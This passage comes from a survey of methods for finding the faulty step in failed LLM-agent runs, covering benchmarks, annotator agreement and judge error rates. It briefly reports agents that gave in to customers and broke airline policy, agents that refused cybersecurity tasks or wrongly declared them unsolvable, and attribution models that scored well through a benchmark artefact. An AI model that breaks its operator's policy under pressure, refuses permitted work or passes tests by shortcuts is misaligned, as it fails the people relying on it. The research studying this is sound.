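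Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs, using GPT-5. "Judge alone" is the same model without the constraints or the checklist.

| Source of the runs | Runs | Median steps | Step accuracy, judge alone | Step accuracy, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash, cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
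| Sample from MAST and Who&When | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The high accuracy on Flash mostly reflects the short runs, since a random guess in a three-step run is right a third of the time. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, but this is a relative gain over a modified Who&When procedure. The gain over the judge alone is between 2 and 13 percentage points. Even this smaller gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the last column uses the best of several configurations for each source, chosen by their results on the same runs. On Flash, the best configuration used the checklist without the violations.

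Constraints can also direct the judge to a symptom rather than the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that, but AgentRx focused on step 51, where a content filter blocked a later action. The same problem would arise in the website run from Terminal-Bench. A constraint that git commands must succeed would point to step 23, and only a check of the current folder would reveal the mistake at step 2.

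### Tracing an error back to its source

FALAT, by Rafi and colleagues, tries to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that inherited it. A model first receives the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer, but not the intermediate steps. It writes down what kind of answer the task requires, how the agents should proceed and where they might go wrong. Rafi and colleagues withhold the intermediate steps because the rest of a run can be fully consistent with an early mistake.

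The model then divides the run into short windows and describes each at three levels: the original evidence, the individual decisions and the overall stage of the work. It uses these descriptions to select candidate steps, such as those that conflict with the expectations or those where the agent's reasoning, action and result are inconsistent.

FALAT then labels the relation between pairs of candidate steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, be unrelated to it, correct it, or introduce a new error. A sixth label marks an earlier step whose result was never used. In the website run, writing the pages builds on the mistaken `cd` in step 2, so the search would go back from the pages to that step. If a later step had corrected the folder, step 2 would no longer be a candidate.

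In FALAT, the model keeps up to three candidate steps and judges whether each one introduced the error and whether correcting it would have produced the expected result. It chooses the earliest candidate that meets both conditions. Because models tend to stick with their first plausible answer, it must then argue for and against this step and the steps within two of it, and it may change its choice. FALAT relies on the model's judgement throughout and, unlike replay-based methods, does not rerun the agent.

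Rafi and colleagues compared FALAT with CHIEF, an earlier method in which a model reconstructs a graph of causes. When both used DeepSeek V3.2, FALAT found the labelled step in 38.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones, while CHIEF found it in 30.0% and 10.3%.

The dependency labels account for only part of FALAT's accuracy. In a test with GPT-5.4-Mini, removing them lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on the algorithm-generated runs and by 3.4 points, or just two runs, on the hand-crafted ones. Removing the three-level description lowered it by 10.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. Organising a long run into manageable parts may therefore help the model more than classifying how the steps depend on each other.

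AgentScope, the method of Bi and colleagues, turns a run into a graph and checks it separately for ten types of failure. A final model call then chooses the violation that best explains the outcome. Using GPT-5.1 without the task's correct answer, AgentScope was no more accurate than the step-by-step procedure. Both scored 25.4% on the algorithm-generated runs, while on the hand-crafted runs AgentScope scored 22.4% and the step-by-step procedure 24.1%. On the researchers' own dataset, AgentScope reached 31.4%, while neither prompting procedure exceeded 3.3%. That dataset favours AgentScope because the researchers had inserted faults of the same ten types into successful runs.

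Other researchers train a model specifically for attribution. AgenTracer-8B, for example, was trained on artificial failures whose faulty step was already known. Rafi and colleagues list its step accuracy as 37.3% on the algorithm-generated runs and 20.7% on the hand-crafted ones.

### Learning without step labels

Labelled steps are expensive, while any working agent produces plenty of successful runs. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, train a detector called OAT on successful runs alone. A language model processes each step, and its internal activations give a vector, a list of numbers representing that step. The vectors of a run form a path, and a small neural network learns to reconstruct the paths of successful runs. (The network is a neural controlled differential equation, which models how the path changes continuously.)

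For a failed run, OAT measures how far each step is from its reconstruction:

eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

Here hₜ is the actual vector of step t and ĥₜ is the reconstructed one. The steps with the largest eₜ are the suspects.

Yeh and colleagues use a different target from the one in Who&When: every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure, even if correcting it alone would not have saved the run. They had 103 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and tested OAT on 88 failed ones. Its F1 score was 0.435, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5. However, picking one step per run at random scored 0.255. Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points, scored 0.411 while treating each step separately, so modelling the path added little.

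On Who&When, OAT's three most suspicious steps included the step labelled as the mistake in 45% of runs, compared with about 30% for three steps picked at random. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reran OAT with a smaller language model and allowed only one guess, which was right in 16.7% of algorithm-generated runs and 10.1% of hand-crafted ones. Such a detector may miss mistakes that look ordinary, such as a `cd` command that prints nothing.

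The same paper presents SOAP, which learns from failed runs without knowing the faulty step in any of them. It relies on the fact that most steps are ordinary, even in a failed run. A small open model processes the runs, and SOAP calculates the main directions in which the step vectors extend. Decisive steps tend to have smaller components along some of these directions, so SOAP gives them higher scores:

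S(t) = 1 / (mean squared component of step t along the chosen directions)

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

The highest score may still belong to a later step that shows the consequences of the error. SOAP therefore passes some of each step's score back to the earlier steps it depends on:

adjusted score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i)

B(i) is a weighted average of the scores of later steps. A later step has more weight if the model attends more to step i when processing it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction.

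Suppose three steps score 1, 4 and 5, and step 3 directs 90% of its attention to step 2 and 10% to step 1. Before the adjustment, step 3 is rated the most likely error. With γ = 0.5, step 2 rises to 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, step 1 rises to about 3, and step 3 stays at 5 because nothing follows it, so step 2 is now rated the most likely error.

Using Qwen3.5-9B and without access to the task's correct answer, SOAP found the labelled error step in 47.6% of algorithm-generated runs and 34.5% of hand-crafted ones. The best GPT-5 method in the same tests reached 25.3% on the hand-crafted runs. SOAP's ranking can also serve as a shortlist, since its top three steps included the labelled one in 74.6% of algorithm-generated runs and 42.5% of hand-crafted ones.

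SOAP uses step labels from a fifth of the runs to tune its settings, including γ and the choice of directions. A simple classifier trained on the same labels scored 43.9% and 20.7%, so SOAP makes better use of them, especially on the hand-crafted runs.

It is less clear that SOAP has learned what errors look like. When the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones and tuned the settings again, accuracy was still 33.3% and 25.3%. Much of the method's success must therefore come from something else, perhaps the correction, which tends to favour earlier steps, or the tuning. The correction raised accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs from 39.2% to 47.6%. On the hand-crafted runs, it added one correct prediction across three test sets of 29 runs.

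### What a model's activations contain

SOAP's results suggest that a model's activations contain information about the faulty step that the model doesn't state when asked. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested this in seven open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations as input. For each step, a probe takes the activations x at its last token and calculates

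s(x) = w · x + b

The weights w and the constant b are fitted to runs with labelled steps. In a new run, the step with the highest s is the predicted step where the run went wrong.

On the algorithm-generated runs, the probes reached 37% to 48%, while the best prompting procedure for each model reached 11% to 24%. On the hand-crafted runs, the probes reached 18% to 29% and prompting reached 4% to 18%. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

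The evidence doesn't fully support that name, because a probe is trained on labelled runs and the prompted model isn't. The probe could learn patterns in the labels that have little to do with understanding the failure, such as that labelled errors tend to come early. In the algorithm-generated runs, they come at the fourth step on average.

A second experiment better supports the idea that the model itself can use the information. Language models contain attention heads, components that draw information from earlier parts of the text. Zheng and colleagues looked for "locator" heads, whose attention at the end of the run falls mostly on the faulty step, and "writer" heads, which most influence the step number in the answer. In an intervention they call grafting, they use a vote across the locator heads to choose a step, then alter the writer heads' activations to favour that step's number.

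Grafting beat the best prompting procedure for all seven models on both parts of Who&When. Qwen 7B's score, for example, rose from 14.3% to 30.2% on the algorithm-generated runs and from 7.1% to 10.7% on the hand-crafted ones. The researchers needed labelled runs to select the locator heads, so the method relies on more than the model's own knowledge.

The gap may also be mainly a problem with small models. The same study includes several newer commercial models, and most do better with ordinary prompting than any probe did on the small models.

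### Accuracy in late 2026

The table gives exact step accuracy on Who&When. The studies used different test runs, so small differences between rows mean little. In ErrorProbe, several model roles analyse a run and a final one identifies the step where it went wrong.

| Method and source | Model | Right answer given | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | Not stated | 52.4% | 35.7% |
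| Prompting (same source) | Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Prompting (same source) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| ErrorProbe (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*) | GPT-5 | No | 49.2% | 16.1% |
| ErrorProbe (same source) | GPT-5 | Yes | 53.4% | 17.2% |
| SOAP (same source) | Qwen3.5-9B | No | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| SOAP (same source) | Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 43.4% | 34.5% |
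| FALAT (Rafi and colleagues) | MiniMax 2.5 | No | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| FALAT (same source) | DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| AgentScope (Bi and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 36.5% | 25.9% |
| AgentScope (same source) | DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 38.1% | 24.1% |
| Random guess (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*) | None | No | 12.1% | 5.1% |

The best methods now find the labelled step in about half of the short runs and in somewhat more than a third of the hand-crafted ones. This is a large improvement on 2025, but an engineer who relied on the prediction alone would still start at the wrong step about half the time or more.

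Much of the improvement seems to come from the models. Simply prompting a recent commercial model works as well as using specialised methods with older or smaller models. Newer models might also improve the specialised methods, but the results for ErrorProbe were mixed. When it wasn't given the right answer, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised its accuracy from 38.6% to 49.2% on the algorithm-generated runs but lowered it from 21.8% to 16.1% on the hand-crafted ones.

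The hand-crafted figures are particularly uncertain. The published percentages for the newest models imply a test set of 28 runs, so Claude Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by a single run. Opus 4.8's true accuracy on these runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. A successor dataset, Who&When Pro, has 12,000 failed runs and should allow much finer comparisons.

Accuracy also depends on how much of the run is available to the method. Who&When records each agent's outputs but not all of its inputs. Zheng and colleagues cite TraceElephant, a 2026 benchmark with complete execution records, as evidence that fuller logs can substantially improve attribution.

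## Do the labels identify one definite fault?

Accuracy figures for finding a faulty step measure how often a method chooses the same step as human annotators. Checking whether a taxonomy, a log statistic or a model's classification matches what happened in a run also requires such labels. A mismatch with a careful label usually means that the method was wrong, provided that each failed run has only one correct diagnosis. If a run can have several, a method's correct answer can be marked wrong, and annotators can disagree without any of them being mistaken.

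### One step, several steps or none

Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a run has at most one decisive step, because only the earliest qualifying step counts. In the website run from Terminal-Bench, either a correct `cd` at step 2 or a check of the current folder at step 6, before the agent had written any pages, would presumably have saved the run. Step 2 counts as the decisive step only because it came first. An engineer could reasonably care more about step 6, since it may be easier to make an agent check its folder than to make it search better.

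Some runs may contain clear faults but no decisive step. Suppose an agent misreads the year in a question at step 3 and makes an unrelated arithmetic mistake at step 20. If someone corrects only step 3 and the agent still gets the sum wrong, the run fails. If someone corrects only step 20, the year is still wrong and the run fails too, so neither step is decisive.

### A second reading of 88 labelled runs

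In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published a study that lets readers compare two careful readings of the same runs. They took failed runs from Who&When and from the human-labelled part of the MAST collection. Claude annotated each run in a separate session, following a four-page protocol with 38 fields. Its main task was to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure and cite where that fault occurred in the record. The researchers did not use the Who&When labels during annotation.

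In a pilot on 20 runs, the researchers found 14 points where the protocol's vocabulary did not fit the record, and they revised it. The final set has 95 annotated failures, 88 of them from Who&When. The study reports no human agreement figures, and Claude's confidence rating was high for only 38 of the 95 failures.

The step Claude marked as the origin was the same as the human-labelled decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. The two were within one step of each other in 52 runs (59%), including 66% of the short algorithm-generated runs and 45% of the long hand-crafted ones. A random guess would come that close about 31% of the time in a nine-step run and 9% in a 33-step run, so the two agree much more often than they would by chance.

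Much of the remaining difference is expected, because an origin can come before the decisive step. Only the 11 origins that come after it conflict with the human labels. Wang and colleagues checked these by hand and concluded that the agents had repaired the labelled error in most of them, and that a different fault had caused the failure. If they are right, up to one in eight of the human labels in this sample are on the wrong step.

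If Claude's reading were scored as an attribution method, its exact step accuracy would be 45%. That is close to the best results on Who&When in late 2026, although Claude was looking for something slightly different. A score of 45% alone therefore doesn't show whether a method is bad at finding what the benchmark labels or good at finding something slightly different.

In 34 of the 95 runs, Claude also recorded a second event that contributed to the failure. In 26 of these runs the second event was a causally independent fault, and in the other 8 it was a scaffold failure. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agents, so nobody knows how many of these runs would still have failed if only one of the two faults had been corrected.

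### One symptom, many origins

Claude also assigned MAST failure modes to the runs, an average of 2.9 per run. Wang and colleagues compared these with the origins, which they classified by phase of work (such as planning, execution or verification) and by what the fault corrupted (such as the agent's knowledge of the task or the messages between agents). Ten failure modes each occurred in at least five runs. For each of these modes, the origins covered between 4 and 11 different combinations of phase and corrupted state.

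The 44 runs labelled "Incorrect verification" had five kinds of fault behind them and eight such combinations. In some of these runs, a verifier approved a solution to the wrong task because a manager agent had passed on a garbled description. The same origin can also produce different symptoms. Faulty planning based on the agent's knowledge of the task was among the three most common origins for each of the ten failure modes.

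The range of 4 to 11 probably understates how informative the labels are. Claude assigned both the modes and the origins, and random errors in either would spread a mode across more combinations. Modes that occurred in more runs also had more chances to appear in different combinations. The most common mode with 11 combinations occurred in 49 runs, while one with 4 occurred in only 5. The label "incorrect verification" narrows down the origin without identifying it, because three combinations account for 31 of its 44 runs.

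### Runs that a content filter ended

While annotating runs of Magentic-One, the system behind Who&When's hand-crafted half, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw runs crash after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. They then ran a fixed text search over all 184 raw logs, which does not depend on Claude's judgement, and found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs and none of the 126 algorithm-generated runs. In 25 of the 26, the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

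The Who&When annotators blamed the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 runs and another agent, usually the web-browsing one, in the other 21. They had to name an agent and a step, so they could not blame the filter or the scaffold.

Some of the 25 labels may still be right, because an earlier mistake may have already ruined the run, or prolonged it until a request triggered the filter. Wang's records fit this explanation, since none of the 95 main faults is a crash of this kind. But the final answers in these runs don't show what the agents would have answered without the crash, and an annotator who used them to judge the agents' work may have misread the run.

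The crashes make accuracy scores on the hand-crafted runs hard to interpret. A method that finds the labelled step in 20 of the 58 runs scores 34.5%, close to the best published results. Its accuracy on the 33 runs that did not end in a scaffold-written answer could be anywhere from 0% to 61%, depending on how many of the 20 are among them. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks mark the runs that end in scaffold-written answers. Scores on the algorithm-generated half do not have this problem.

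### What agreement measures

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on how they prepared, so high agreement doesn't by itself show that their labels are correct. MAST's kappa of 0.88 and the improvement in Li and colleagues' study both came after the researchers had rewritten their definitions. By then the annotators had agreed on how to describe the runs, though the runs themselves were no clearer.

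Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, report low agreement among annotators even with a shared guideline and worked examples. They gave two copies of a model different halves of a puzzle and had them solve it by exchanging messages. Four experts then labelled 100 of these conversations, half of them successful, by answering four questions about each. The experts did not know the score, the model or an automated judge's labels. The table shows their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

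| Question | Agreement among the four experts | Model judge's agreement with the expert majority |
|---|---|---|
| Could every claim be traced to information that one of the agents had? | 0.398 | 0.707 |
| Did an agent ask the other for a specific fact? | 0.650 | 0.668 |
| Did the agents combine their information before the decisive claim? | 0.694 | 0.725 |
| Did the receiving agent recompute the answer before accepting it? | 0.567 | 0.508 |

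The lowest agreement is on whether a number appears in either half of a puzzle, a factual question that a program could often check. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of finding every invented value in a long transcript. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that a question has no definite answer.

The model judge agreed with the majority on this question much more than the experts agreed with one another. Sun and colleagues suggest that a majority vote cancels out individual differences in strictness. This is plausible, but it means the judge was compared with a more consistent standard than the experts were, so the comparison does not show that the judge was better than an expert.

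Model judges also disagree with each other. For MAESTRO, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B the same final responses, correct answers and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a response was correct, but differed considerably on the type of failure. In one case, a system replied that its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. GPT-OSS-120B classified this reply as an empty prediction, and Gemini as a wrong fact or entity. Neither label fits well, because the reply was not empty and did not name a wrong country. The list had no type for a refusal, so better categories might remove some of the disagreement.

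### Benchmarks that accept several answers

Many benchmarks settle disagreements before publication. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experts labelled runs independently, then discussed the uncertain cases until they reached consensus. They looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, which is yet another definition of the fault. Users of the final labels cannot tell which cases needed discussion.

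*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements between analysts. The paper argues that a diagnosis depends on what the analyst thinks a correct run would have looked like. If one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another thinks starting with code is equally acceptable, they will blame different steps.

The MP-Bench benchmark has 289 failed runs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, the same two systems as in Who&When. Three professionals, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently reviewed every run. For each step, they recorded whether it contributed to the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead.

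Of the steps that at least one of the three expert annotators flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. These shares imply that when one annotator flagged a step, each of the other two also flagged it about 48% of the time on average.

This is strong evidence that experts list different faults, but weaker evidence that they would disagree about the main one, because they were told to mark every contributing step. Three experts might all consider step 4 decisive and still differ over which later mistakes to include. Since they did not discuss their labels, the data also don't show whether they disagreed or someone overlooked a mistake.

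MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts flagged them and compares a model's ranking with theirs. The score is based on discounted cumulative gain:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here gᵢ is the value of the step the model ranks i-th. nDCG is the DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose three experts flagged step 4, two flagged step 9 and one flagged step 12, and each vote is worth one point. A model that ranks the steps 9, 4, 12 has a DCG of 2 + 3/1.585 + 1/2, or about 4.39. The ideal order gives 4.76, so the model's nDCG is 0.92. On a benchmark that accepted only step 4, the model's first choice would score zero.

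On the hand-crafted runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an nDCG of 0.44 for its top five steps, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. On the automatically generated runs, it reached 0.79, compared with 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look bad at attribution by accepting only one answer. Their comparison can't establish this, because the runs, models, labels and scoring all changed at once. A model that scores 0.44 could also still be making many real mistakes. Scoring the same predictions against both kinds of label would show how much of the earlier poor performance came from the labels.

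### Planting a known fault

Researchers can avoid arguments about the correct label by inserting an error into a run. Who&When Pro does this by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. The faulty step is known in advance, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that attribution methods can often identify it without understanding the failure.

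In 310 of 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based game, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, because the steps after the run resumed contained no reasoning. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 diagnosed 58.8% of the runs correctly.

Small models trained on these labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the inserted error, these models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9. The trained models had relied on the gap in reasoning that the insertion left.

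Which method scores higher can also depend on whether the errors are natural or planted. AFTraj, another benchmark, contains 108 failures with planted errors and 55 with natural ones. A simple classifier that uses only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Both methods scored 50.3% overall, so GPT-4.1 would have scored higher if a larger share of the failures had been natural.

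Most of AFTraj's natural failures come from one type of task, so the tasks may explain some of this difference. Still, to get a definite answer by planting an error, researchers have to make the failure somewhat artificial.

### New systems and stronger models

A set of labels that works well on the runs it came from may not suit later ones. The best evidence that MAST applies to new systems is the kappa of 0.79 that Cemri and colleagues reported for two systems they had not used to build it. This figure shows that people could apply the existing definitions consistently to those systems, but it does not measure how many failures the definitions missed. The runs that Cemri and colleagues list for both systems also used GPT-4o, the model behind three of the five original systems, so the test provides little evidence about stronger models.

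The same failure categories can fit different systems even when the frequency of each category varies widely between them. Cemri and colleagues found that AppWorld often stopped too early, whereas OpenManus tended to repeat steps. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer system design and agent coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Percentages from one system are therefore a poor guide to what will go wrong in another.

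In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports that an early taxonomy for Jarmak's own experiments left out the failure modes that dominated the runs, although public taxonomies covered related ones. The third revision was based on reading the local runs and separated failures along more dimensions. This is one engineer's experience, and outside readers cannot check the counts because the annotations are not public.

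Jarmak also warns that a measured level of agreement applies only to the definitions used at the time. When researchers revise a category to suit a new model, they have to test agreement on it again. Updating a taxonomy for new agents can keep it relevant, but its figures from different years are then no longer directly comparable.

### Useful without being unique

Defenders of labels can accept most of this and still argue that a diagnosis can be useful without being the only correct one. Jarmak recommends giving each run one primary label, for the first upstream failure that materially reduced the chance of success, and allowing additional tags. For example, an agent might plan to change the wrong module, edit it, run a test in the wrong folder and misread the result. Counting all four errors equally would give long runs too much weight, whereas counting only the primary label keeps the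 totals interpretable.

To choose the primary label, the annotator asks whether the failure could have happened the same way if an earlier step had been correct. If the annotator cannot tell from the record, the cause is left unresolved. Jarmak also treats repeated disagreement as information about the taxonomy. For instance, if two reviewers keep disagreeing about whether to label cases "planning" or "retrieval", the distinction may depend on information missing from the log.

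Repairs offer some support for this view. In ChatDev, an agent acting as chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement, which MAST labels "disobey role specification". Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say, and task success rose by 9.4%. Adding a check of the program against the overall task raised task success by 15.6%. But such a check could catch many kinds of error, so the improvement does not show that "verification" was the correct diagnosis for any particular run.

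Sun and colleagues tested their four labels more directly. In 67% of failed conversations, the model judge found at least two of the four problems, so any single label would have been partly arbitrary. The researchers then added four instructions to the prompt, one for each problem. Together, these closed 38% of the gap between two models that each had half a puzzle and one model that had the whole puzzle. They then repeated the test, leaving out one instruction each time.

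The experts had agreed most on the label for whether the agents combined their information, and this label was also the best single predictor of the gap. When the researchers removed the corresponding instruction, the other three still closed 36% of the gap. When they instead removed the instruction to recompute the answer, the remaining three closed 10%. On one family of puzzles, the benefit disappeared when they removed the instruction to make only traceable claims, which corresponded to the label the experts had agreed on least. The margins of error are wide, especially for that last result, but a label's usefulness for repair does not seem to depend on how well experts agree on it.

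### Testing rival labels

Researchers tested these repairs by changing a whole system and measuring its average success. To find out whether a particular run has one definite fault, they would need several people to label it without seeing one another's answers or a shared draft written by a model. They would also need to publish every original label, because the steps to test are those where the labelers disagreed.

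Suppose one expert blames step 5 and another blames step 12. Researchers could correct step 5, step 12, or both, and rerun the agent from there several times. If only the correction at step 5 leads to success, the second expert was probably wrong. If either correction works on its own, both experts identified a valid place to intervene. If the agent succeeds only when both steps are corrected, the run had two faults. MP-Bench already contains much of what this test requires, since its annotators wrote down what the agent should have done at every step they flagged.

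## What each method costs and how far its counts can be trusted

Researchers who agree on what "no verification" means can still misjudge how often agents fail in this way, either by examining too few runs or by labelling some of them incorrectly. People read slowly, so errors in rates from manual studies come mostly from small samples. A language model can label every run, but its mistakes affect the whole count.

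### Cost per run

Cemri and colleagues paid an average of $1.80 per run to have o1 check for the 14 MAST failure modes. Longer runs cost more, and the average for each system ranged from $0.37 for AppWorld to $4.14 for OpenManus. At those averages, all 1,642 runs cost about $2,900 in total.

In the manual studies, readers spent between 20 minutes and two hours on each run. Even a reader who took only 20 minutes would have to be paid $5.40 an hour to match o1's average price per run. With rules, most of the effort goes into writing and debugging them, and researchers seldom report how long that takes.

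| | People | Rules over logs | Language-model annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cost per run | 20 minutes to 2 hours per reader | Almost nothing, after unreported setup time | $0.37 to $4.14 with o1 |
| What it can find | Faults nobody expected, including some that need outside evidence | Events that someone has described exactly | Faults that someone has described in words, and some new ones |
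| Repeatability | Kappa of about 0.7 to 0.9 after training | Identical on the same logs | 81% agreement between two passes in one test |
| Main error in its rates | Too few runs | The same cases missed every time | False flags for rare failures, missed cases of common ones |

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* shows why keyword search, the cheapest method, may not be enough. The researchers suspected that some agents were refusing to do cybersecurity challenges. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" turned up a few cases, but reading the runs showed that many refusals used other words. A language model did far better. On 400 samples, its judgments of whether the agent had refused matched a researcher's labels almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.998.

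Refusals are usually explicit, so this score is weak evidence about harder labels such as "false premise". The check also revealed agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, so the researchers widened their definition to include them. They then tested the new version on the same samples that prompted the change. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using fresh runs for such a test, because instructions fitted to one set of runs may do worse on others.

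Kirgis and colleagues also discuss the objection that log analysis is too expensive. A run's log can contain a million tokens, and a model may have to read it several times while researchers refine their instructions. The same money could pay for more runs or tasks. They reply that the model analyzing the log processes it in full only a few times, whereas the agent had to process its context at every step.

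This is convincing for an annotator that reads each run once or twice. It is less convincing for AutoTraceGT, the system in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, which makes many model calls per run. Its developers consider it suitable only for offline analysis. But more runs are not always a good alternative. In the airline benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues studied, repeating the 25 faulty tasks would only have given a more precise estimate of a misleading score.

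### Failures that a sample can miss

If a failure mode occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

If a team reads 150 runs and never sees a certain failure, the failure could still occur in up to about 2% of runs, at 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, the team would need about 3,000 runs. Reading them would take 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each, and labelling them would cost about $5,400 at MAST's average price of $1.80 per run.

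These figures assume that the annotator recognises the failure whenever it appears. One that recognises only 77% of cases, as o1 did in the MAST test, would need about 3,900 runs. The figures also assume that the runs are independent. Repeated attempts at a task often fail in similar ways, so 3,000 attempts at 30 tasks would contain much less information than attempts at 3,000 different tasks.

Small samples also make the rates of common failures imprecise. If 30% of 150 runs skipped verification, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. A 10-point difference between two systems with 150 runs each could be due to chance.

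### How wrong labels distort a rate

In the MAST test, o1 had a recall of 77% and a precision of 83%. If experts marked 15% of the possible labels, o1's specificity was about 97.2%, meaning it correctly left that share of absent failures unmarked.

Suppose this annotator labels 10,000 runs for a failure that occurs in 1% of them. It flags 77 of the 100 runs that contain the failure and 2.8% of the other 9,900, which adds 277 false flags. The reported rate is therefore 354 in 10,000, or about 3.5%, and nearly four in five flagged runs do not contain the failure.

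The same error rates have a different effect on common failures:

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 78% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 41% |
| 15% | 13.9% | 17% |
| 40% | 32.5% | 5% |

This annotator overstates the rate of failures that occur in fewer than about 11% of runs and understates the rate of more common ones. It can also make a repair look less effective than it was. If a change to the scaffold halves a failure's rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 4.3% to 3.5%, and an engineer might conclude that the change achieved little.

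When recall and specificity are known, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0354 + 0.972 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.972 − 1), or 1%. Medical researchers use this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator from a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval.

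For rare failures, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 98.0% instead of 97.2%, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of about 2%. If it were 96.4%, the formula would give a rate slightly below zero. The MAST test can't rule out either value. Its 21 runs included roughly 250 cases where a failure was absent, and about seven of these were wrongly flagged, so the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99%.

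### When error rates do not carry over

The 97.2% specificity is also an average over 14 failure modes, and it clearly does not fit all of them. Cemri and colleagues had their annotator label 400 runs by systems using open models, and it flagged "information withholding" in two. At that specificity, it would have falsely flagged about 11 runs even if no agent had withheld anything. Applying the correction with the pooled figures gives a rate of −3%, which is impossible.

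Other modes probably have more false flags than the average. Cemri and colleagues warn that the annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms, because the labels for some pairs of modes were correlated (up to 0.63). Such confusion lowers the recall for one mode and adds false flags to another.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring errors separately for each label. For *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a person and a model both labelled 225 runs by a multi-agent system for industrial work, and the paper reports the model's performance for each type of hallucination. The model flagged 141 (92%) of the 153 runs in which the person had found a hallucination of some type. The two did not always agree on the type, so this figure would be a poor guide to the model's recall for any particular type.

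Error rates can also differ between the systems under comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as

J = recall + specificity − 1

which is the denominator of the correction. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses has a J of 0. As J gets smaller, any mismatch between the assumed and the actual error rates has a larger effect on the corrected result.

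Fiedler had models judge whether answers to exam questions were correct. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 when judging answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In a simulation with a weak judge and a large difference in J, this shared correction made the comparison less accurate than using the uncorrected scores.

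These tests did not involve agents, but the same problem could affect a comparison of two agents. Kirgis and colleagues used a model judge to count how often agents gave in to customers who pressed them to break an airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar success rates. The true ratio is probably larger if the judge wrongly flagged both agents equally often, but it is smaller if the judge detected GPT-4 Turbo's violations more easily. People would have to label some runs from each agent to find out.

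### Correcting a model's count with a human sample

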